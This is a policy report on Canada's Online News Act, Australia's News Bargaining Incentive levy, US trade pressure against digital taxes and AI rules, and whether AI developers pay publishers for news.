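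A better study would compare Canadian outlets with similar ones that the block did not affect. Suppose traffic to Canadian outlets fell by 10%, while traffic to comparable American outlets fell by 6% over the same months. The block would explain about 4 percentage points of the fall, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers could also compare Canadian outlets that relied heavily on Facebook with those that did not. Parker and colleagues recognised in 2024 that they needed a larger, perhaps international, comparison group. No such study appears to have followed by December 2026. The CRTC's *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025* also said it was too early for a full analysis of the Act's effects.

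### Was the law to blame?

Maxime Cohen, a management professor at McGill, blames the Act for the damage (Cohen 2025, in *Digital Disruption in News Media*). He had financial support from Meta and help from the consultancy Analysis Group. He argues that newspapers' real problem is competition for advertisers, which a law about the price of news can't solve. Canadian newspapers' advertising revenue fell from an average of C$3.7 billion a year in 2004–2010 to C$1.2 billion in 2018–2022. Google's C$100 million replaces about 4% of that loss.

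He also argues that Meta acted rationally in blocking news because it gains little from it, and that the block deprived publishers of a free way to reach readers. In his view, the Act forces Meta to decide what counts as news, may distort competition by covering only two companies, and distributes Google's money without rewarding quality.

Cohen's figures on advertising come from public statistics and are a sound reason to doubt that any bargaining law could restore what newspapers lost. His argument about the block is weaker as a criticism of the law alone, because he and the Observatory cite the same losses and disagree only about whether Meta was responsible. The Act gave Meta a reason to leave, but Meta chose to leave and refused the kind of settlement that Google made. The government should have expected that Meta might withdraw, since Meta had already done so in Australia. The point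 about quality is correct, because the formula pays the same for an hour of investigation as for an hour of rewriting press releases. But a regulator that judged quality would threaten the independence of the press.

### Bargaining power or need?

Who got paid in Australia depended largely on bargaining power. Google and Meta wanted to avoid designation, so they had most reason to satisfy publishers whose complaints a minister would notice, mainly large companies with national audiences. Small publishers did best when they negotiated together, as the members of Country Press Australia and the 24 publishers in the Minderoo group did. Size was not always enough, however. Once Meta thought it had signed enough deals to avoid designation, it refused to make one with SBS, a national broadcaster.

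Need was not a criterion under the Code. The Treasury wrote that the Code was "not designed to redistribute resources across the news sector", and arbitration would not have changed this. A small newspaper that gets half its readers from Google needs help more than a national newspaper with loyal subscribers, but an arbitration panel would have had to weigh what the newspaper gained from being on Google, so its dependence would have counted against it. The government helped such papers separately, with A$15 million in grants for small and regional publishers. It found 208 applicants eligible, an average of about A$72,000 each. Its 2026 rules are also meant to steer more of the platforms' own money towards small publishers.

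Canada's formula removed bargaining over individual shares. Postmedia and The Tyee get the same rate per journalist, and Google can't leave out a publisher that criticises it. But Google and the government still negotiated the total, and the government's caps set the broadcasters' share. The formula also bases payments on staff numbers instead of need, so a newspaper that has to lay off half its reporters loses half its payment. It doesn't compensate anyone for Meta's withdrawal, so a local paper with three eligible journalists gets about C$41,000 a year whether it used to get 2% or 40% of its readers from Facebook.

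## How did Australia try to remove the option of dropping news?

In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian news deals or sign new ones, and publishers lost about A$70 million a year as a result. This did not break the law, because the Code imposed duties only on companies that the minister had designated, and Meta was not one of them. The opposition senator Sarah Henderson nevertheless later accused Meta of breaking the law, in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*. Google renewed some of its contracts, according to UTS (2026).

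The obvious response was to designate Meta. This was becoming easier because the clauses that would have ended publishers' deals on designation were expiring along with the deals. But Meta could still have dropped news after being designated, as it had in Canada, and publishers would then have lost their audience on Facebook without gaining any money. The government later called this a loophole in the Code.

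Rod Sims, the former head of the ACCC, wanted parliament to amend the Code to treat a platform as carrying news whether it did or not. Arbitrators would still have set the price. However, the Code requires them to weigh what the news is worth to the platform, which seems hard to do for a platform that carries none. The government instead chose a charge that does not have to be calculated from the value of news.

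### How the News Bargaining Incentive works

The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive on 12 December 2024. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, and it came into force a week later. Under the Incentive, a platform owes a charge on advertising revenue whether or not it carries news, but it can reduce the charge by paying publishers.

According to KPMG's tax briefing *Australia* (2026), a company is covered if it meets two tests. It must run a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search engine with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian advertising on those services. Ministers and the opposition expected Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn to qualify. The definition of a search engine excludes services that mainly use a large language model to answer questions.

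The charge is 2.75% of that advertising revenue. *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (Stan and Gray, 2026) gave the rate as 2.5%, the figure in the bill before a last-minute amendment. The charge is based on revenue from two years earlier, so the 2026–27 charge uses revenue from 2024–25.

A platform can reduce the charge under four main rules:

- Each dollar it pays to a small or medium news business, broadly one with an annual turnover below A$50 million, takes two dollars off the charge.
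- Each dollar it pays to a larger news business takes off A$1.50.
- It gets no reduction at all unless it has new spending with at least eight separate news groups that year.
- Payments to any one group can remove no more than 25% of the charge, counted after the uplift to A$1.50 or two dollars.

A platform that spends more than it needs to can carry the excess forward to later years, but only from a year in which it reached eight groups. It gets no refund if its deals are worth more than the charge.

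The tax system makes deals even more attractive. The charge is not deductible for company tax, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*, while AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* describes the deals as deductible.

### What a platform would pay

A platform with A$4 billion of Australian advertising revenue would owe 2.75% of that, or A$110 million. Spending on deals with large publishers offsets the charge at 1.5 times its value, so about A$73 million would clear it. Spending on deals with small publishers counts double, so A$55 million would be enough.

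| What the platform does | What it pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Signs enough deals, all with large publishers | A$73.3 million | At least eight groups of its choice |
| Signs enough deals, all with small publishers | A$55 million | At least eight groups of its choice |
| Signs deals worth A$73.3 million with only seven groups | A$183.3 million | The seven groups, plus all eligible publishers |
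| Signs no deals and keeps news | A$110 million | All eligible publishers |
| Signs no deals and drops news | A$110 million | All eligible publishers |

Company tax widens the gap. If a platform deducts A$73.3 million of deals from its taxable profit at Australia's standard rate of 30%, the deals cost it about A$51 million after tax, less than half the charge.

Under the 25% cap, one group's deals can remove at most A$27.5 million of the charge. A large group reaches that limit when it is paid A$18.3 million, and a small one when it is paid A$13.75 million. Eight small groups would have to receive nearly A$7 million each to clear the charge, which is a large sum for a business with turnover below A$50 million. A mix of large and small groups is more realistic. Paying four large groups A$15 million each would remove A$90 million, and paying ten small ones A$1 million each would remove the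 remaining A$20 million, at a total cost of A$70 million.

The platform could also concentrate the money in fewer groups than the eight-group rule suggests. Deals with four large groups at A$18.3 million each would eliminate the whole charge, and the other four deals it needs could be tiny. Neither KPMG nor the law firm JWS's summary, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), mentions a minimum value for a deal. The tax commissioner can cancel the benefit of a scheme designed to avoid the charge, which might deter deals that exist only on paper, but a small, genuine payment to a country newspaper would be hard to challenge.

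If one publisher asks for too much, the platform can approach another registered publisher, although few of them are large. This limits the bargaining power of the eighth publisher to sign, which comes from the platform losing the benefit of the other seven deals without an eighth.

### Can a platform still drop news?

The Incentive doesn't require any platform to carry news, but a platform no longer saves money by dropping it. The platform in the example owes A$110 million whether or not it carries news.

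A platform could even sign deals and block news at the same time. JWS explains that payments count if they either support the production of news or relate to news that the platform makes available, so Meta could in principle pay eight publishers to report the news and still keep their stories off Facebook. The publishers would be paid but would lose their Facebook readers. A local paper that depends on Facebook for its audience therefore gets less protection from the Incentive than its income from a deal would suggest.

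To escape the charge altogether, a company would have to close its service in Australia or let it shrink below the thresholds, which would rarely make sense. If the platform in the example keeps A$30 of profit from every A$100 of advertising, it earns A$1.2 billion a year in Australia and would be giving that up to save A$110 million. The charge's weakness is that a company that cannot profitably leave can still ask its home government to object.

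### Where the money goes if there are no deals

Ministers say they would prefer to collect nothing. Under a separate law, the News Journalism Payments Act, the government passes whatever the charge raises to news businesses. Ten per cent of the money is available for grants, including support for Australian Associated Press, the national newswire. The government divides the rest according to how many journalists and editors each registered publisher employs to produce core news to publish online, with extra weight for small, regional and diverse outlets.

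If the platform in the example signed no deals, publishers would share A$99 million under this formula, and a publisher with 5% of the weighted staff would get just under A$5 million. Like Canada's formula, it pays for staff rather than bargaining power. It excludes presenters and sports commentators. Henderson wanted it to include people who mainly write opinion, arguing that senior journalists often do so.

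Publishers as a whole would therefore receive more money if platforms refused to sign deals. Publishers would share the A$110 million charge, whereas platforms could clear it with A$73 million in deals. The government offers this discount to encourage private bargaining, but it reduces the total that publishers receive.

Man of Many, an online publisher with a stake in the outcome, objects that the extra weight for small, regional and diverse outlets applies only to money from platforms that refuse deals. If the law works as the government hopes, there will be no such money. Man of Many is right about the payments scheme but leaves out the help for small publishers in the Incentive. A platform gets a third more credit for paying a small publisher than for paying a large one the same amount, and it must have deals with eight groups before it gets any credit.

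### How lobbying changed the drafts

The government took 20 months to turn its announcement into law. It had promised a consultation paper for early 2025 but published it in November. The plan appeared to stall after the Trump administration threatened tariffs, according to UTS (2026). Meanwhile, Capital Brief's *Australian publishers on edge as Meta strikes AI news deals* reported that Meta was not in talks with any of Australia's largest media companies and had signalled that it would not consider deals until the government settled the details. A company has good reason to wait when it can't know how much credit a deal will earn. Announcing a future charge may have delayed the deals the charge was meant to bring about.

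A first full draft appeared in April 2026, and the main terms then changed three times in August.

| | April draft | Revisions of 3 August | Bill introduced on 13 August | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Revenue that counts | All Australian revenue | Australian digital advertising | Australian digital advertising | Australian digital advertising |
| Groups needed | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
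| Most that one group's deals can remove | 25% | 16.67% | 25% | 25% |
| Credit for small publishers | 170% | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| LinkedIn | Excluded | Included | Included | Included |

The narrower revenue base helped the platforms. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said in an interview published by Treasury Ministers (2026) that the government wanted to target the part of each business that uses news, and that the higher rate would keep the total about the same. If the same companies are charged, that requires advertising to make up about 90% of their Australian revenue, since 2.25% of A$100 equals 2.5% of A$90. Edward Hurcombe, a media researcher quoted in RMIT's *News Bargaining Incentive overhaul delivers wins for smaller publishers*, thought the government was "somewhat yielding to criticism from big tech".

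LinkedIn lost its exemption in the same revisions. In the Australian Government's *Press conference, Canberra*, ministers explained that professional networks had grown since 2021 and that their users now shared a lot of news. LinkedIn may still be able to argue that it is not social media under the Act. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a briefing by an American technology trade association, points out that the Act defines social media by interaction for "social purposes", which do not include business purposes.

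Large and small publishers disagreed over the cap, which limited how much of the charge deals with one news group could remove. On 3 August the government lowered it from 25% to a sixth, which press reports rounded to 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the businesses that employed the most journalists, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). Within ten days the government restored the cap to 25%.

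On a charge of A$110 million, the lower cap would have let a platform earn credit on at most A$12.2 million in payments to a big publisher, down from A$18.3 million. A group with 15% of the country's weighted editorial staff would get almost A$15 million from the payments scheme, so under the lower cap it might have done better if the platform had refused all deals. This supports the two companies' complaint, although they also had a financial interest in making it.

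Small publishers also gained from these negotiations, but by less than the higher minimum suggests. According to Mediaweek's *Labor retreats on tech levy after media backlash*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese secured the opposition's support by agreeing to raise the minimum from six groups to eight and restore the 25% cap. Henderson reported that Country Press Australia, the association of regional newspapers, responded very positively. In the earlier versions, a platform using only the minimum number of groups had to spread its credit evenly, because the cap was a quarter each for four groups and then a sixth each for six. Eight groups would have needed a cap of 12.5% for the same effect. With the cap back at 25%, four of the eight required groups can receive nearly all the money.

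### Is the charge high enough?

The last argument was about the rate. In Treasury Ministers' *Interview with Andrew Clennell, News24* (2026), Mulino said Treasury modelling showed that 2.5% would return publishers to their position under the earlier deals. Henderson cited a Treasury estimate of A$200–250 million a year and objected that publishers had already been getting A$250 million in 2021. Media companies also wanted compensation for inflation. Mulino replied that advertising revenue had been growing faster than inflation, so the payments would rise with that revenue. The government still accepted 2.75% in the final days, raising the charge by a tenth.

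Treasury's estimate implies a very large revenue base. If platforms paid A$200 million in deals, all with large publishers, those deals would offset A$300 million of the charge, which is 2.5% of A$12 billion in advertising revenue. Yet UTS reported Australian revenue of only A$1.98 billion for Google and A$1.46 billion for Meta in the previous year. At the old 2.5% rate, the two companies together would have owed A$86 million and could have offset all of it with about A$57 million of deals.

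The likely explanation is that the Act includes revenue that the companies' local accounts leave out. KPMG notes that the Act covers advertising aimed at Australian users even when the parties to the contract are abroad. The tax office's ability to identify that revenue will matter far more to publishers than the quarter of a percentage point the opposition won at the end.

### The case against the law, and the government's answer

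Meta called the draft "grossly unfair" in June 2026, as The Straits Times' *Meta lashes out at Australia’s bid to make tech giants pay publishers* (2026) reported, and said it breached Australia's trade agreement with the United States. CCIA argues that because a platform owes the charge even if it carries no news, the charge has no meaningful connection to whether the platform benefits from news. CCIA adds that the burden falls mainly on American companies and the benefit goes to Australian ones.

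In Treasury Ministers' *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026), Mulino said that the law covers any platform above the thresholds, including TikTok, wherever it is based. He said that platforms benefit from news without paying properly for it. He also said that the government wants commercial agreements rather than revenue, and that any money it collects will go straight to the media.

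This reasonably answers the accusation of discrimination, but not the point about news. The ACCC's original case was about dividing a shared gain. A platform that carries no news has no such gain to divide, so the charge can't be a price for anything it has taken. Mulino's explanation that the government was targeting the part of the business that uses news doesn't fit a law that also charges platforms without news.

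The Incentive is easier to defend as a tax on digital advertising that pays for journalism. Governments often tax one activity to fund another that benefits the public. But if it is a tax, ministers should have to explain why four advertising businesses ought to fund journalism when other profitable companies don't, and why those four should get a discount for choosing the recipients themselves. The government described the charge as an incentive to bargain because the 2021 deals had been popular with publishers and it wanted to revive them.

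### Results by December 2026

Publishers welcomed the law, and Nine called it "a significant milestone" in its results announcement of 26 August. As of early December, there appear to be no reports of a platform signing a deal to reduce the charge, paying it, or withdrawing a service because of it. This is weak evidence of the companies' intentions, because such contracts are usually confidential and the first deadlines have not yet passed.

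The charge applies from the 2025–26 financial year, which ended before parliament voted. Companies have six months from the end of the financial year to file a return, so the first returns are due by the end of December 2026. Payment is due 21 days after the assessment. Companies must file even if their deals reduce the charge to zero, so the tax office will learn what each company says it paid, which the Treasury's reviewers could not find out under the Code.

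A deal reduces a platform's charge only if the parties finalise it before the platform's reporting period ends, according to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*. Google and Meta report by calendar year, so the period for the first charge appears to be 2025, when Meta was turning publishers away. Temporary rules allow more kinds of deal to count at the start, including some with unregistered publishers. They also allow advertising that a platform buys from a publisher to make up to 40% of a deal's value. Unless those rules help it, Meta may owe the first year's charge in full. It has until 31 December 2026 to finalise deals that would reduce the second year's charge.

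## What happens when the companies' home government takes their side?

Australia's levy left Meta little to gain from dropping news, so the company looked to Washington for help. In June 2026 it publicly drew attention to the "trade action" the United States had taken against other countries that taxed American technology firms (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). After an appeal like this, the host government risks more than the loss of news links or a search engine. Its farmers and steelmakers may lose sales because of a law that has nothing to do with them.

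### How a complaint becomes a trade dispute

Meta can't bring a trade case against Canada or Australia itself. Their agreements with the United States let governments bring complaints against each other, but give American companies no general right to sue the host government. Meta has to persuade the US government, which can act in three ways.

The home government can complain under its trade agreement with the host country. The two governments first hold consultations, and if those fail, a panel decides whether the law breaks a promise in the agreement. The most relevant promise is national treatment, which means treating foreign companies no less favourably than local ones. If the panel finds a breach and the host government keeps the law, the home government may withdraw trade benefits of similar value. Canada's agreement with the United States exempts cultural industries from most of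 its rules, but it also lets the United States respond to a cultural measure with one of equivalent commercial effect. Canada could therefore face a penalty for a law that supports its newspapers even if the exemption covers that law.

The United States can also act alone, under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. The US Trade Representative, who heads the country's trade negotiations, investigates whether a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and whether it burdens or restricts American commerce. If so, the United States may impose tariffs without asking any international panel. USTR (2026) reached such a finding in November against 14 economies over their manufacturing capacity. An investigation can begin before a law is in force. According to Xinhua's *U.S. launches Section 301 investigation against Germany* (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer cited a bill that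 Germany was still fast-tracking when he opened an investigation into German drug prices.

The United States has used Section 301 against digital taxes before. In 2020, after investigating France's digital services tax, it announced 25% tariffs on US$1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them while governments negotiated new international tax rules.

The quickest way for the US government to help its companies is for the president to threaten a tariff. That became harder in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs imposed under an emergency powers law, as Dynamic Business reported. Tariffs are still possible under Section 301, but the investigation they require can take up to a year.

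### Canada gives up its digital services tax

Canada's digital services tax faced all of this except Section 301. The tax was 3% of any revenue above C$20 million a year that large digital companies earned from Canadian users, starting with revenue from 2022. The Biden administration requested consultations under the trade agreement in August 2024, but Canada kept the tax. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025 and would have cost American companies an estimated US$2 billion.

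On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed. The threat to the wider trading relationship achieved what a formal complaint had failed to achieve in ten months.

Giving up the tax did not bring Canada a trade deal. By October 2025 the United States was charging 35% on many Canadian imports, though it exempted goods covered by the North American trade agreement, according to the BBC's *Canada will restart trade talks when 'Americans are ready', says Carney*. The talks had also broken down again, this time over an advertisement criticising tariffs. The tariffs might have been higher if Canada had kept the tax, but Canada gave it up in return for a meeting, which left it with one less thing to offer in exchange for an agreement.

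### Did Canada nearly exempt Meta?

The Online News Act survived 2025, but Meta spent much of 2026 trying to get an exemption from it. Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, began promoting a deal on television early in the year. In November she told Politico that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of 2026 and that the trade talks would "very likely" resolve the matter. Heer doubts that Meta would bring back links it had to pay for, and reads her remark as an attempt to pressure the government.

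By then the talks had already failed once. Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended them on 21 August and, in a statement, blamed last-minute changes to the American terms. *Five Things* (Baxter, 2026) reported that American duties of 50% on $28 billion of Canadian goods took effect that night and that Canada prepared to match them. Greer blamed "new demands and walkbacks" by Canada. The Logic noted that Carney did not specify the American changes, so his announcement does not show whether they involved the news law. By early November the two governments had revived the talks but had no final deal, according to *Canada and U.S. revive trade talks but key terms remain unsettled* (Murray, 2026).

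In mid-November Politico reported that Meta and the Canadian government had been close to an agreement before the August collapse. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) sets out the terms, which Politico attributed to one unnamed official. In return for an exemption, Meta would stop blocking news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and pay for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money.

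If that account is right, Meta would be offering far less than Google did. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), the offer apparently includes no payment for links, only a search for AI licensing deals with publishers that Meta prefers. The blog argues that this would return publishers to the position they were in almost ten years ago, when Meta chose which of them to pay. Publishers could also lose Google's money in the longer run, because Google's exemption expires in 2029 and it would have little reason to renew at C$100 million a year if Meta had got the same release for two salaries and a promise to negotiate.

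It is also unclear how the government could fulfil its reported offer. The offer would be hard to reconcile with the criteria the CRTC must apply to any exemption, so ministers would probably have to loosen the regulations or ask parliament to amend the Act.

The culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to comment and called the discussions with Meta confidential, which implies that there had been some. Two weeks earlier, he had said that the Online News Act and a similar law for streaming services "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

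Publishers say there is no deal. Paul Deegan, who runs the trade association News Media Canada, met the minister's office in August and saw "zero evidence" of a shift away from the Act (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*). In November he told MediaPolicy.ca he was confident the deal was only a rumour, because only about half a dozen people on the Canadian side knew what was in the trade talks and none of them was talking. That is a reason to distrust Politico's source, but also to distrust Deegan's own claim, since he is not one of the half-dozen.

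| Claim | Basis | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Meta expects the trade talks to bring news back | Curran, speaking on the record | Confirmed as Meta's view only |
| Meta and the government discussed restoring news | Miller called the discussions confidential | Not denied, and in effect acknowledged |
| The two were close to a deal in August | Politico's report | Unconfirmed, and publishers doubt it |
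| Meta offered commercial deals and two salaries for an exemption | One unnamed official | Unconfirmed |
| The government has granted Meta an exemption | Nobody; Unifor was still urging the minister to refuse one on 2 December | No sign of it |

The parliamentary committee on Canadian heritage has advised the government to uphold the Act in trade negotiations, but the cabinet doesn't have to follow that advice. The trade union Unifor is more flexible and would accept a deal that brought in at least as much as Google's C$100 million a year.

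Canada could also put pressure on Meta through its own regulator, the CRTC, but has not done so. Some small Canadian outlets still post Canadian Press stories on Meta's services every day, according to MediaPolicy.ca, and a legal challenge over this had been before the CRTC for 290 days by late November. If the CRTC decided that Meta was making news available, the company would have to bargain or enforce its block more thoroughly. Such a ruling during trade talks would probably also provoke Washington.

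### Canada turns to public money

Canada's retreat is easier to document in streaming, because the government has announced it. The CRTC had decided that foreign streaming services must spend 15% of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programming. In June 2026 the government said it would undo that decision and give the industry $600 million a year instead. It presented this as a way to keep Canadian content affordable. In the November budget, it confirmed the money but funded only one year of it.

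Geist counts about $1.5 billion of new or renewed support for culture and news in that budget. He opposed both laws from the start, and his view that taxpayers have replaced the platforms as funders fits the streaming law better, because Google is still paying under the news law. But the budget makes the Online News Act easier to trade away, since publishers with a larger tax credit have less to lose if Meta never pays.

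*Culture change* (Collins, 2026) reports that when the talks collapsed, Bloc Québécois leader Yves-François Blanchet called on Carney to bring back both the digital services tax and the streamers' contributions. Unifor was still asking for the contributions in December. If the government had given them up to get a trade deal, it had lost the money without getting the deal.

### Australia passes its levy anyway

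Australia faced similar threats but still legislated. In April 2026 the Trump administration called Australia's approach "foreign extortion", according to *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026). In June Meta claimed that Australia's free trade agreement with the United States obliges it to give American companies "treatment no less favourable" than their Australian peers. Parliament passed the levy in August, and some Republicans called for retaliation, one of them calling Australia a "loser country".

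The legal claim is arguable. The levy's thresholds don't depend on nationality, but a law can still discriminate if its burden falls almost entirely on foreign companies. A panel would have to decide which Australian companies to compare with Meta and Google. No Australian search engine or social network comes near the thresholds, so the United States would need to argue that the right comparison is with Australian media groups, which also sell digital advertising but receive the money instead of paying it.

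Gao traces the dispute to a rule about a century old, under which countries tax a company's profits where the company does its work. A country where the company only has customers has limited rights to tax it. Under this rule, most of the profit that Google and Meta make from Australian users is taxable elsewhere, so a charge on Australian revenue looks like an attempt to get round it. Australia answers that its users help to create the profit. Before the law passed, Gao argued that the levy looked much like a digital services tax, and the US government evidently agrees.

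In September, PIJI, an Australian group that campaigns for public interest journalism, reported in *If the US takes a swing over the NBI* (2026) that experts thought US retaliation was almost certain but bearable. Three months later, the United States does not appear to have opened a Section 301 investigation into the levy or imposed a tariff because of it. This is only weak evidence that the threat was empty, because an investigation takes months to prepare and the tax office has not yet collected any money from the levy.

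Australia does face higher American tariffs, but for other stated reasons. In June the United States proposed a 12.5% tariff on dozens of countries that it accused of failing to block imports made with forced labour. Australia's trade minister, Don Farrell, said the increase had nothing to do with his country's response to modern slavery (InDaily Queensland, *US tariffs ‘not linked’ to Australia’s slavery laws*, 2026). If he is right, the official reason for a tariff may not be the real one, and Washington could punish the levy without mentioning it. Still, most of the countries on that list have no such levy, so this tariff can't be a response to one.

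### Does trade dependence explain the difference?

The obvious explanation is that Canada has more to lose. It sells three-quarters of its exports to the United States, while Australia sells about a twentieth of its goods there. Australia's main exports to America also tend to be exempt from US tariffs. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia disadvantaged under new US tariff regime* estimates that exemptions cover about 60% of them, leaving Australian exporters with perhaps $1.6 billion in extra tariff charges.

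By a rough calculation, Australia can accept about twenty times as much added risk of American trade penalties as Canada can. Duties of 50% on $28 billion of Canadian goods would come to $14 billion a year if trade stayed the same. If holding out against Meta would eventually bring Canadian publishers $100 million a year, as much as Google pays, it is worth doing only if it raises the chance of such duties by less than about 0.7 percentage points. An Australian levy that produces the A$200–250 million a year the Treasury expects is worth having unless it raises the chance of a $1.6 billion penalty by more than about 13 to 16 points. These figures are only a guide to scale, because American importers would bear part of the cost in both cases and trade would shrink.

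But Canada relied on the American market just as heavily in 2023, when it passed the Online News Act, so dependence doesn't explain the timing. The change came when an American president became willing to risk the whole trading relationship over digital laws. Australia's plan also appeared to stall for much of 2025 after tariff threats.

Dependence on exports to the United States explains other countries' decisions poorly. Britain and India each send about a fifth of their exports there. India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, before it had a trade deal, while Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it reached an agreement with Washington a month later. Dependence determines how much a threat can hurt, but governments still decide whether to give way.

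Two domestic differences probably made Canada's and Australia's responses diverge further. Meta had already removed news in Canada, so it could offer to restore something that many publishers and readers missed. In Australia, it still carried news and was asking the government to give up money without offering anything new in return. The Australian opposition also wanted a higher levy, so the government had little to gain at home by backing down.

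### Did American pressure change foreign AI rules?

The same pressure has reached laws on AI, mainly the European Union's AI Act. One part of the Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. Another part applies directly to frontier AI developers, because it places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and further safety duties on those who develop the most capable ones.

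In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. In April the American mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice that explains how model developers can comply with the AI Act. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. The chip threat is especially relevant to AI because a country that lost access to American chips would struggle to build or run its own models.

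Up to that point the Act had hardly changed. The European Commission said in July 2025 that there would be no pause, published the code a few days later, and let the duties on general-purpose models begin on schedule on 2 August. A joint trade statement that month contained no promise to change the Act.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI. They were due in August 2026 and would instead take effect as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Days later the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to the delay in May 2026.

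American pressure probably wasn't the main reason for the delay, though it may well have made the delay easier to propose. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The Commission also didn't delay the start date of the rules for general-purpose models, in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most at stake. If American tariffs had been the main reason, one would expect the relief to go to American developers first.

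South Korea's experience was similar. In a November 2025 trade document, the government promised that its rules for digital services, including those for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. Its general law on AI still took effect in January 2026, although the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

American pressure has therefore had its clearest successes against taxes. A tax is easy to single out in a negotiation because its cost to particular American companies is known, and a government can cancel it over a weekend. The cost of safety duties is harder to estimate. These duties also matter less to exporters' profits than to public protection, so a trade negotiator may not ask for their removal until a regulator imposes a large fine. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in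 August 2026, so the AI Act has not yet faced the kind of pressure that led Canada to drop its tax.

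## Are AI developers being made to pay for news?

AI developers are mostly not being made to pay for news. Neither Australia nor Canada has extended its bargaining law to stand-alone AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Britain lets publishers withhold their work from Google's AI features but sets no price for that work. Some developers pay for news under private licences with publishers they choose.

### When the answer replaces the link

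The bargaining laws were written for platforms that show a headline and send readers to the publisher's site. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI answers break that arrangement by giving readers the substance of a story without a visit. It cites research in which people clicked a result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of searches without one. The summaries may not cause the whole difference, since they may appear more often on questions that need only a short answer. But people clicked a link inside the summary in just 1% of the searches that showed one.

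Most assistants that answer questions about current events use retrieval-augmented generation, which Friedmann (2026) describes in *Great Disappearance Acts*. The system converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of stored documents. It passes the closest matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This process doesn't change the model, whereas in training the developer adjusts the model using huge amounts of text, long before anyone asks the question.

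| Use of a news story | What the publisher gets without a deal | Who has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Link in search or social media | Visits from readers who click | Large platforms, under Canada's Act or Australia's levy |
| Retrieval for an AI answer | Perhaps a citation, and few visits | Search engines that add AI summaries fall under Australia's levy; stand-alone assistants do not |
| Training a model | Nothing | Disputed under copyright law |

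Publishers have more bargaining power over retrieval than over training. They can't easily withdraw a story that a model has already been trained on, but a developer needs new reporting to answer questions about current events.

### Why Australia left AI assistants out

According to JWS, the 2026 levy covers search engines, including those that use large language models to summarise or interpret results, but not services that solely or primarily use such models. KPMG describes the excluded services as those that generate answers without an underlying internet search. The two descriptions conflict for an assistant that searches the web and then writes its own answer. Many assistants' developers would owe nothing anyway, because the levy applies only to companies that earn more than A$250 million from Australian advertising. Local publishers wanted the levy to cover OpenAI, arguing that AI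 services affect news traffic even when they earn little from advertising (Sinha 2026, *Include OpenAI in Australia's news bargaining incentive, local publishers say*).

Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, gave the government's reason in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Melissa Clarke, AM, ABC Radio National* (2026). He said the prime minister had announced a separate process to examine copyright and protect creators. This makes some sense, because a charge on advertising can't settle whether a developer may copy articles to train a model. But copyright protects a journalist's wording, not the facts, so a developer whose assistant restates the facts in different words may owe nothing even under a strict copyright law.

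Copyright reform may also weaken publishers' position. In October, 63 media organisations asked Australian politicians to reject proposed changes that would let AI companies train on copyrighted material, according to Editor and Publisher's *Dozens of international media organizations back Australian creatives*. Park (2026), in *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help*, lists the exclusion of AI companies as one of the levy's four main problems.

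The definition could also exempt Google from the levy. Google is rebuilding Search around AI answers, which publishers complain about. If Search came to rely primarily on a language model, Google could argue that it was no longer a search service under the Act.

For now, the levy may give Google and Meta an advantage in buying AI licences, because paying to license news for AI answers could plausibly reduce the levy they owe. OpenAI would not owe the levy, so it would not get this reduction.

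### Canada considers a change

Canadian legislators have advised the government to act on AI, but it hasn't yet done so. In April 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee proposed that AI developers should have to get creators' authorisation, pay them and be open about what they use. A later committee report, quoted by MediaPolicy.ca, recommends that the government "consider updating the Online News Act" for AI, which doesn't commit anyone to paying.

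The culture minister, Marc Miller, complained in March that AI companies "cannibalized and regurgitated" the news, but said the question was how to make sure companies acted responsibly, not whether to reopen the legislation (Karadeglija (2026)). A copyright lawsuit that Canadian publishers brought against OpenAI in late 2024 was still undecided that month (Karadeglija (2026)).

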